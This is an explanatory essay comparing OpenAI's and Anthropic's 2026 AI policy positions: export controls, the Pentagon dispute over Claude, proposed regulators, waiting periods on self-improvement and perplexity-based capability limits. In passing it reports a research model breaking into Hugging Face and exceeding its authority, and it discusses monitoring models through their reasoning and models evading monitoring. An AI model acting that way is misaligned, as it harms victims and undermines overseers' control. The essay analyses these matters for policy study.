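Amodei and Altman differ more clearly over which countries should have AI. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that share advanced chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Altman told Politico that he wants America to lead but doesn't want only Americans to benefit. He thinks export controls treat chips like centrifuges for enriching uranium, although a company can train a model in one country and send it to another through a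 cable. But training the model still takes many chips, and running it for millions of people takes more, so controls can slow a rival state down even if they can't keep every model inside a border.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in June that Anthropic builds AI to protect people while OpenAI gives them tools. This is a fair description of their emphasis, since Amodei writes more about dangers and Altman more about freedom, but it fits their policies less well. Amodei, for example, would give people a powerful tool by granting anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that case. A shopkeeper fighting to keep a licence could then check the agency's evidence with an equally good model. OpenAI also protects people by barring its models from helping with weapons of mass destruction.

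### Handing decisions to AI

Power could also pass from people to AI systems. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters often begin with driverless cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people who insist on driving put lives at risk. The same reasoning could extend to any decision that AI makes measurably better than people do.

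Mills supported the story with several of Amodei's past remarks. In February Amodei told the New York Times that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. He offered this as one possible future, and has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even where they make worse decisions than AI. Mills also mentioned an old product slide, revealed in litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

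Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that a single ruler might decide faster but people shouldn't give up self-government for speed. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it finish a task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

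His distinction works well for the car, because the passenger still chooses the destination, but it doesn't cover the imagined economy. Deciding whom to reward is a political question, and a system that decided it for everyone would be governing. But imagining such a system is different from recommending it, so the Axios story is better evidence of what some Anthropic employees believe than of what Amodei wants.

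The belief extends beyond Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls it a "silent consensus" in the AI industry. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying in a lecture that people share it because they think the outcome "is inevitable", not because they think it is good. He developed the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which OpenAI published as his personal view. Altman has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", so he and Amodei have almost the same stated position.

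A handover could happen without anybody choosing it. Claude was already writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, The Straits Times reports. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. An engineer who can't follow any of the changes to a program has lost control of it, even if every change still needs the engineer's approval. Both companies sell agents that make this more likely, so Altman's opposition to a handover doesn't by itself protect anyone from it. Amodei suggests one safeguard, which is that developers may have to limit how far AI builds its successors without human supervision.

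### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to limit what the American government could do with Claude. It had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic loosened some of its usual terms for national security work but kept two bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

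Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline on a later court opinion. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept similar wording, and Anthropic refused a day before the deadline. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

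A limit of "any lawful use" rules out crimes, but it may still allow much of the surveillance that Anthropic wanted to prevent. Amodei points out that American law lets the government buy data that people have given to private companies, such as internet providers, and analyse it in bulk. Until recently nobody had enough analysts to read millions of browsing histories, but an AI system could read them all and work out who was ill, in debt or planning to attend a protest.

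Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is narrower than the ban suggests. In February he told CBS that democracies might eventually need them if their adversaries deployed them first. In his June essay he calls for a complete ban only on their domestic use. For other uses, he wants courts, legislators and senior officers to oversee the weapons, perhaps with a legal panel able to switch them off. He worries that a drone army would carry out an unlawful order that human soldiers might refuse.

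The Pentagon also has a serious argument. Voters can't remove the head of a software company as they can a government, so it seems wrong for that person to decide how the country defends itself. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work. Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The fear has some basis, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests. But OpenAI trains its models to do the same, and it agreed to do classified work for the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out.

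OpenAI's agreement limits what Anthropic's refusal could achieve. Hegseth's instruction covered the Pentagon's AI contracts in general, so other suppliers faced the same demand. If one company withholds its model and another supplies an equally good one without the restriction, the first avoids taking part but doesn't prevent the use it objects to.

A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from someone else, but the Pentagon's label also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. The Pentagon applied the label through two designations under separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful because the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September a court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

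That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude, although Press Rundown reports that the judges delayed when it takes effect. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The two rulings concern what the government may do to a developer that has refused to allow a use the government wants. Together, they suggest that the government may stop relying on that developer if it has a genuine security reason, but may not punish the developer for its opinions. Neither ruling settles whether a developer may forbid such a use.

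There are good reasons to let developers refuse some government uses of their models. Developers often know best where a model is unreliable, and a government that can force any company to build its surveillance tools has one less check on its power. But a contract is a weak limit on state power, because the company's next chief executive can drop the clause and a competitor doesn't have to include it. Amodei seems to accept this, since he wants Congress to ban the domestic use of autonomous weapons and stop the government from buying data for bulk analysis. A contract allowing "any lawful use" would then exclude much of what Anthropic objected to, whichever company held it.

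### Amodei's aviation-style regulator

Amodei proposed giving the government more power over AI companies while he was fighting it over its use of Claude. His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Until 2026 Anthropic had mainly asked for transparency laws, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have led companies to put their effort into the wrong things. Amodei says he saw this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy, and warns that unimportant rules can take 95% of the effort. Mythos Preview convinced him that the dangers were now clear enough for binding rules.

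Under his plan, the law would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A qualified outside body would test the model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government would review the results and could block or reverse the release if it judged the risk unacceptable. A public agency could run the tests, or the government could authorise and inspect private testers. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

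If the testers found that a new model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, the government could hold it back until the developer added filters and the model passed another test. The government's power would cover only the four dangers, so holding a model back because the president disliked its answers about elections would be unlawful.

That restriction would be hard to enforce. An official who wanted to punish a company could say that its cybersecurity results looked worrying, and few outsiders could check. The administration that would first have held this power had just blacklisted Anthropic, and the San Francisco judge found that it did so partly because of the company's opinions. Amodei calls for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but his essay doesn't explain how this protection would work. Much would depend on whether the testers published their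 findings and whether a company could appeal quickly to a court.

The plan also focuses on release. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release, so a power to block deployment would not have prevented the break-in. Tests for loss of control might have revealed the danger, but only if they had been run before OpenAI began using the model internally.

Anthropic's position on state laws is less clear. It helped pass SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York in 2025, and supported SB 315 in Illinois in 2026. All three are transparency laws, and Anthropic has also asked for a federal standard. But a draft federal bill that leaked from the company this autumn would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz considered it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" for that reason. A single national rule is simpler for companies and can be stricter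 than the state laws it replaces. If it is weaker, the public loses existing protection, and Congress may not return to the subject for years.

Amodei's essay contains no proposal on liability, which leaves open who would pay if a model passed its tests and then did great damage. He thinks his plan may soon be too mild, and that governments may have to treat later systems more like nuclear material than like aircraft if those systems threaten humanity as a whole.

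### What OpenAI wants

Altman made a similar proposal to Congress in May 2023, suggesting that a new agency should license the strongest AI models and withdraw licences where necessary, according to 虎嗅网. In September 2026 he welcomed the idea of a federal safety framework (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*). In October he told Politico that he supported restrictions and tests for frontier models but opposed licences for models one or two generations behind, even if some bad things happened as a result.

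The most important difference between the two plans is probably how they decide which models to cover. Amodei's threshold is an amount of computing power, so unless somebody keeps raising it, it will cover more models each year, including many that have fallen behind the frontier. Altman's threshold would move with the frontier, so a model that needed testing in 2026 might be exempt by 2028.

Altman's version protects small developers, and it makes sense where defences catch up quickly, as they often do in cybersecurity. Defences catch up much more slowly in biology, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen in 2026 might be just as dangerous in 2028. A sensible law could exempt older models from cybersecurity rules much sooner than from biosecurity rules.

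In August 2026 OpenAI backed SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had supported a year earlier. The law requires AI companies to publish a safety framework and a plan for reducing catastrophic risks, and to report any loss of control of a model. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI also asked California to go further and cover the monitoring of models during development. That request is more substantial than the endorsement, since SB 53 had already passed. Unlike Amodei's proposed power over releases, it would cover research models like the one that broke into Hugging Face a month earlier.

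Politico asked Altman whether OpenAI should bear unlimited liability when its models exceed their authority. He said he was not a lawyer, but thought the industry would need new liability rules for what models do during training. He left it to policymakers to decide who should pay, and did not say whether the new rules would make it easier or harder for a victim such as Hugging Face to sue.

### How a voluntary system came to resemble licensing

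While the companies were proposing laws, the Trump administration was gaining control over releases without legislation. In June 2026 it issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a greater role for government.

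On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are laws against sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Because an online model has foreign users, such an order can force a company to take it down. The department allowed the models to return on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

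No rule requires a company to get permission before releasing a model, but a company that doesn't ask has good reason to fear an order to withdraw it. The Information has since reported that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls if AI labs did not cooperate with the government. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks is likely to treat a government request as an order.

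This gives the government much of the power Amodei wanted for it, but few of the safeguards. His regulator would judge models on outside tests in four named areas. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so companies and voters can't easily tell what standard a model must meet. The arrangement did let the government act within weeks, which Congress has not managed in years. But its speed and secrecy also make it easy for the government to favour friends. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has asked for licensing in this form.

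### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after Anthropic lost in the Washington court, Amodei went to the White House with other AI executives, and Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for OpenAI. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

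Altman told Politico that the accord was not for show, but also that OpenAI would have done everything in it anyway. If so, the accord changes nothing at OpenAI, though it may still matter at companies that had done less. The accord is only a promise, so a signatory can ignore its auditor without breaking the law. That makes it more like the companies' own safety frameworks than like an aviation regulator, although outside auditors would be an improvement on companies assessing themselves.

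### Where the demands overlap

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Which models should rules cover? | Those above a threshold of computing power | Those at the frontier, with no licences for older generations |
| What should the law require? | Outside tests before release, security and incident reports | Tests of frontier models, published safety plans, incident reports and monitoring during development |
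| Who may stop a release? | The government, for four dangers | Altman proposed licences in 2023 but has since stressed their limits |
| State laws | Backed three; its leaked draft bill would override many | Backs California's and wants it extended |
| Liability | No proposal in Amodei's essay | New rules for behaviour during training |
| Abroad | A coalition of democracies and tighter chip controls | Altman favours an international inspectorate and doubts chip controls |

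OpenAI and Anthropic both support laws on frontier models, outside testing and the reporting of serious incidents, which is more than Huang or Sacks would accept. Congress could pass all of these measures without settling any of the two companies' disagreements. Both also say they don't want one company to control AI. Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Amodei relies more on legal checks. Competition keeps customers from depending on a single supplier, but it also gives each company a reason to hurry, which is why Altman wants inspectors as well.

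OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to launch a joint standards body around the end of 2026 without waiting for Congress, but they disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others, 虎嗅网 reports. If the body did the testing, the government could later authorise it as one of the private testers in Amodei's plan. Until then it would have only the powers its members gave it, and a member that disliked a result could leave.

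## How far and by what means to slow development

OpenAI and Anthropic both want to slow frontier development without halting it, but they propose different means. Anthropic wants developers to wait between finishing a model and using it to build the next one. OpenAI wants them to agree on a limit to how capable models may become, and to raise it as safeguards improve.

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, so the measures he has proposed can be judged by whether they would gain that much time.

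### Amodei's three steps and Altman's reply

Amodei changed his mind about the speed of AI development for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models were getting better at building their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which he thought every frontier company should treat as if its own models had done it.

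Amodei's September plan would let training continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had. As a first step, every frontier company would give embedded evaluators permanent access to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. He considers this step the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic immediately committed to it, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. In October Anthropic said it could still require narrow redactions.

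Next, frontier companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to get. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. According to ABC News, he compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. Those treaties suggest that rivals may be willing to accept a limit, but this one would be harder to enforce because satellites can't photograph training methods as they can missile silos.

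Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He saw no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, whereas Amodei thought some forms of coordination would need government help.

### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei outlined a law with five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using a new one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
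2. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period would limit how quickly companies could use a new model to improve later ones.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

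The law would cover training and internal use, closing the gap in Amodei's June plan, which focused on releases. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law. He would let states pass stricter rules in most areas, writing that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Axios).

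David Sacks objected that the law would reach well beyond the frontier. According to the technology site InfoQ, he said sample legislation Anthropic had handed out in Congress covered any model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. He put today's frontier models at about 10<sup>27</sup>, a hundred times more. The count would include later training, so he thought a start-up adapting an open model might face audits and embedded evaluators. If he described the draft correctly, it conflicts with Amodei's assurance that the rules fall wholly or mainly on frontier companies. Raising the threshold would fix this without changing any of the five principles.

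### How the waiting period works

AI companies have used models in research for years, for example to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would then build the next one, with no person intervening or understanding the process. Amodei calls this "full" recursive self-improvement. He thinks AI can't do it yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try.

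The waiting period is meant to break the cycle. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Its researchers would have to rely on older models for that work, while people could study the new model for faults that it might otherwise pass on. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version by itself. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait that long before using the model in research meant to improve later models' capabilities. During the wait, it may still use the model for alignment or cybersecurity work if it has found the model to be safe. Without that exemption, the wait would also delay the work it is supposed to make time for. But alignment and capabilities research overlap. A method that makes a model follow complicated instructions more reliably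 may make it both safer and more useful, and Anthropic will have to decide whether the exemption covers such work.

Amodei presents the trial as a small first step. He argues that even 14 days prevents the shortest cycle, in which a model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends. The wait also gives people some time to examine the model first. Anthropic may lengthen it later and says it will publish any changes. A short trial also reveals problems, such as researchers who can't tell which uses are allowed, before a mistake would hold up work for months.

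### How much time it would gain

Häggström found the offer so inadequate that it left him almost speechless. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would make AI impossible for Anthropic to stop. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, less than three months. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days, which at least reaches the lower end of the year or two Amodei hopes for.

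These totals are upper limits because they assume no progress during the waits, when researchers would in fact keep working with the previous model. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model makes them 30% more productive than the one before. Work that takes 14 days with the old model would then take just under 11 with the new one, so each 14-day wait would set them back a little over 3 days, or about 19 days over six models. If each new model doubled their productivity, the total delay would be 42 days.

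The AI Futures Project made a much more detailed estimate and also found delays far below the simple totals. Lifland gives the median results for two milestones, which are very uncertain:

| Waiting period | Simple total over six models | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
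| 60 to 90 days | 360 to 540 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Even the longer wait would therefore gain much less than a year, and that estimate generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland still likes the method. He calls the 14-day trial "non-negligible", thinks it is good practice for longer waits, and wants the legal minimum to exceed 90 days.

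He is less keen on Amodei's fifth principle, under which permission to go on depends on whether safeguards have kept up with capabilities. He expects disputes over such judgments, because the science of measuring these risks is still poor. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could check a cap by counting chips and hours, whereas they would have to argue about whether a model is aligned well enough. But a cap would also slow harmless research, and companies could still make progress by using the permitted computing power more efficiently.

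### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

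Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. Yet Lifland's model suggests that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland himself considers slightly too low. The figures differ because Amodei is counting how long one model has to wait, while Lifland is estimating how much later the whole field reaches a dangerous level. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so a training run that starts late may still produce a better model than it would have in November.

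The company's other changes could matter more if they last. It has moved dozens of technical staff from teams that improve capabilities to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and plans to move more than 100 others. It now reviews important new training methods for their effect on alignment before adopting them. It also held back some public releases until it had better filters against misuse, and restricted internal use of another model during further testing.

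### OpenAI's evolving limits

A few hours after Amodei published his November essay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

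OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. For example, if a finance minister relied on a system whose reasoning no official could follow, the minister could still reject its advice but would have no way to know when to do so.

Where the first limit fell would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Developers now do this partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested developers might have to invent a better method before going further. But Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

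### Perplexity

OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. At each step, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. Suppose it gives three tokens in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, 1/4, is their geometric average. Perplexity is one divided by this average, so it is 4 here and would be 1 for a perfect predictor. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if four tokens were equally likely.

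Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called *log-perplexity* or *loss*. In this example it is about 1.39, and lower is better. OpenAI measures it on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training so that models can't memorise the answers. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models began solving open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 at that point.

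Pachocki (2026) published these scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* even though they show competitors where OpenAI stands. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, a perplexity of about 2, and admits he doesn't know what they will be. His uncertainty is a strong argument for this kind of limit, because a company can't test for an ability nobody has thought of.

OpenAI may reach that range soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the acceleration is a flaw in the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tests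 on only a small amount of text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that this explains the acceleration.

### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

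The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and now accounts for much of what models can do. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out some of Kaplan's figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's own index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
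| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling at 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could lower or raise its score by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Even if no company cheats, scores from different companies aren't directly comparable. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token and scores a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1/4, and scores 4. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would appear closer to a shared limit. Each company also tests its models on its own private code. Kaplan therefore thinks outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall, but not the scores.

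He also warns that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's experience supports this, since the company suspects that reinforcement learning contributed to the Hugging Face break-in.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that models with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true at OpenAI and Anthropic, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, which would still gain far more time than a 14-day wait. But companies under a cap would have a strong incentive to put more effort into reinforcement learning, so they may progress faster than past rates suggest.

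Pachocki would base limits on "perplexity and other measurements", not perplexity alone, which could include much of what Kaplan wants. Kaplan offered to collaborate on shared measures, and Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two companies are close to agreeing on what to measure, but they haven't agreed on a threshold at which anyone would stop.

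### Rivals and China

Amodei wants a law because voluntary restraint wouldn't bind a careless rival. But Trump has pushed back against calls for a slowdown, and Zuckerberg and Huang reject a common pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but asks why the public should let the industry police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Anthropic would stay ahead if every company slowed equally.

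The US lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, limits how long an American slowdown could last. If the 60-to-90-day wait added 360 to 540 days over six models, it would use up the whole lead. By Lifland's estimate, the wait would use up less than half of a 12-month lead, but it would also gain much less time for safety research. The United States can therefore slow down modestly by itself without losing its lead, but probably not for the year or two that Amodei wants.

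He hopes to lengthen the lead with tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on China's remote use of data centres, better protection of model weights and action against distillation. Mowshowitz agrees that America has such tools, and thinks its lead is already long enough for reasonable precautions. These measures could also help negotiations by giving Chinese leaders a reason to make a deal, but they could just as easily persuade those leaders that a slowdown was a way to keep China behind.

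### The antitrust lawsuit

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to give customers less. If companies agree to stop improving their products, customers can sue, even if the companies had good intentions. On 18 September, lawyers for four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini made a similar claim against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California.

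The plaintiffs say the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). On the day Amodei published his first essay, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other paying users across the country. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026) notes that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

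The case looks weak on these facts, since praising an idea in public isn't obviously an agreement to do anything. But OpenAI's common limits would be much easier to challenge, because competitors would be promising one another not to improve their products beyond a certain point. The lawsuit could therefore discourage the kind of coordination that would slow development most. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies or "at least enable" them. Altman is right that OpenAI can do a great deal without waiting for an exemption, but this applies only to steps it takes alone.

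### How to recognise a real slowdown

A company can announce a delay that changes nothing. A LessWrong reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another expected a whistleblower to expose a fake pause. Outsiders shouldn't have to depend on whistleblowers, because embedded evaluators could check the company's records.

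Computing power would be one of the most useful things to check, because a company that was really slowing down would use less of it to improve capabilities. A company that paused pretraining but moved the same chips to reinforcement learning would still be improving its models, just by a different method. To check the waiting period, evaluators could look at which models the research teams used and when, how much of the work done with a new model in its first 14 days was counted as safety research, and whether that label was fair.

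Progress should slow too. Outsiders can now follow the loss curves of both companies, and a curve that flattened over several models would be better evidence than an essay. They would also need to check other measures of capability, since models can improve a great deal while their loss hardly changes. And they would need figures for models that a company uses only internally, because it can delay a release without slowing its research.

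How a pause ends is also informative. If a company resumes training on a date it chose beforehand, outsiders learn little about whether the safety work got done. The pause would be more convincing if the company named the safety improvement it was waiting for, missed its planned date because the improvement wasn't ready, and let evaluators confirm it before training resumed. It would be most convincing if the company kept waiting even after a rival had released a stronger model and its own customers were leaving.

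## How the companies argue in public, and whether to believe them

Few people read loss curves or evaluators' reports. Most know OpenAI and Anthropic through headlines, adverts and remarks on stage, which mix factual claims with opinions and insults.

### What the headlines left out

Altman qualified his October remark about accepting "bad things". He meant accepting them in exchange for AI's benefits and people's agency, he expected the harms to occur "as society figures out the resilience", and he ruled out accepting catastrophic risk. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (Forster, 2026) includes none of these qualifications in its headline. TechSpot's headline, *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"*, omits the benefits. *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (Sunil, 2026) has a fairer headline, which continues "in exchange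 for AI benefits". All three headlines omit his refusal to accept catastrophic risks, though Sunil's summary includes it.

Two other outlets put "some harm" in quotation marks in their headlines, as if Altman had said it, but in the remark Stanciuc quotes under one of those headlines, Altman says "some bad things". In Kanchwala's headline, Altman calls harm "an acceptable price", which is a reasonable paraphrase but not a quotation.

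Leaving out Altman's exclusion misleads readers most, because it can reverse his meaning. TechSpot's report opens by saying that Altman told people to accept the bad things AI will bring, including the potential end of humanity. He had excluded that outcome, as the report shows near its end.

Altman is partly to blame, since "bad things" could mean anything from spam to a plague. The headlines also left out his most useful admission, that the "lighter touch" regulation OpenAI wants will let some harm through. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and frequent critic of AI companies, attacked Altman's motive instead of debating that position on its merits. He summed up Altman's message as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful". Even if Marcus is right about what Altman wants, the benefits could still be worth the harm.

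### What the companies say about each other

The table splits each of the main attacks of 2026 into a claim about facts, a judgment about what matters, and an accusation about motive.

| Statement | Factual claim | Value judgment | Attack on motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's adverts, February | Chatbots that carry adverts will slip them into personal advice | AI should be free of adverts | Rivals put advertisers before users |
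| Altman's reply, February | OpenAI would never run adverts like that | Free access for everyone matters | Anthropic is dishonest and wants to control what people do with AI |
| Amodei's memo, March | OpenAI's safeguards for Pentagon work are mostly for show | A supplier should refuse such terms | OpenAI wanted to calm its own staff |
| OpenAI memo, April | Anthropic overstates its yearly revenue by $8 billion | A positive message is better than restriction | Anthropic wants a small elite to control AI |
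| Altman on "doomerism", September | Some people spread fear to gain power | Doomerism and blind optimism are both bad | The same as the factual claim |
| Altman on Anthropic, November | Neither company really knows what the other is doing | Developers need more caution | None |

Anthropic's Super Bowl adverts showed chatbots interrupting personal advice to sell something. Altman wrote on X that they were funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI's rules forbid that kind of advertising. He was right about the rules, and anyone can open ChatGPT and see whether OpenAI follows them. But the adverts were also a prediction about where OpenAI's incentives would lead, and a company can change its rules when it needs money. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI that month and had no competing chatbot to sell, raised a similar worry in the New York Times.

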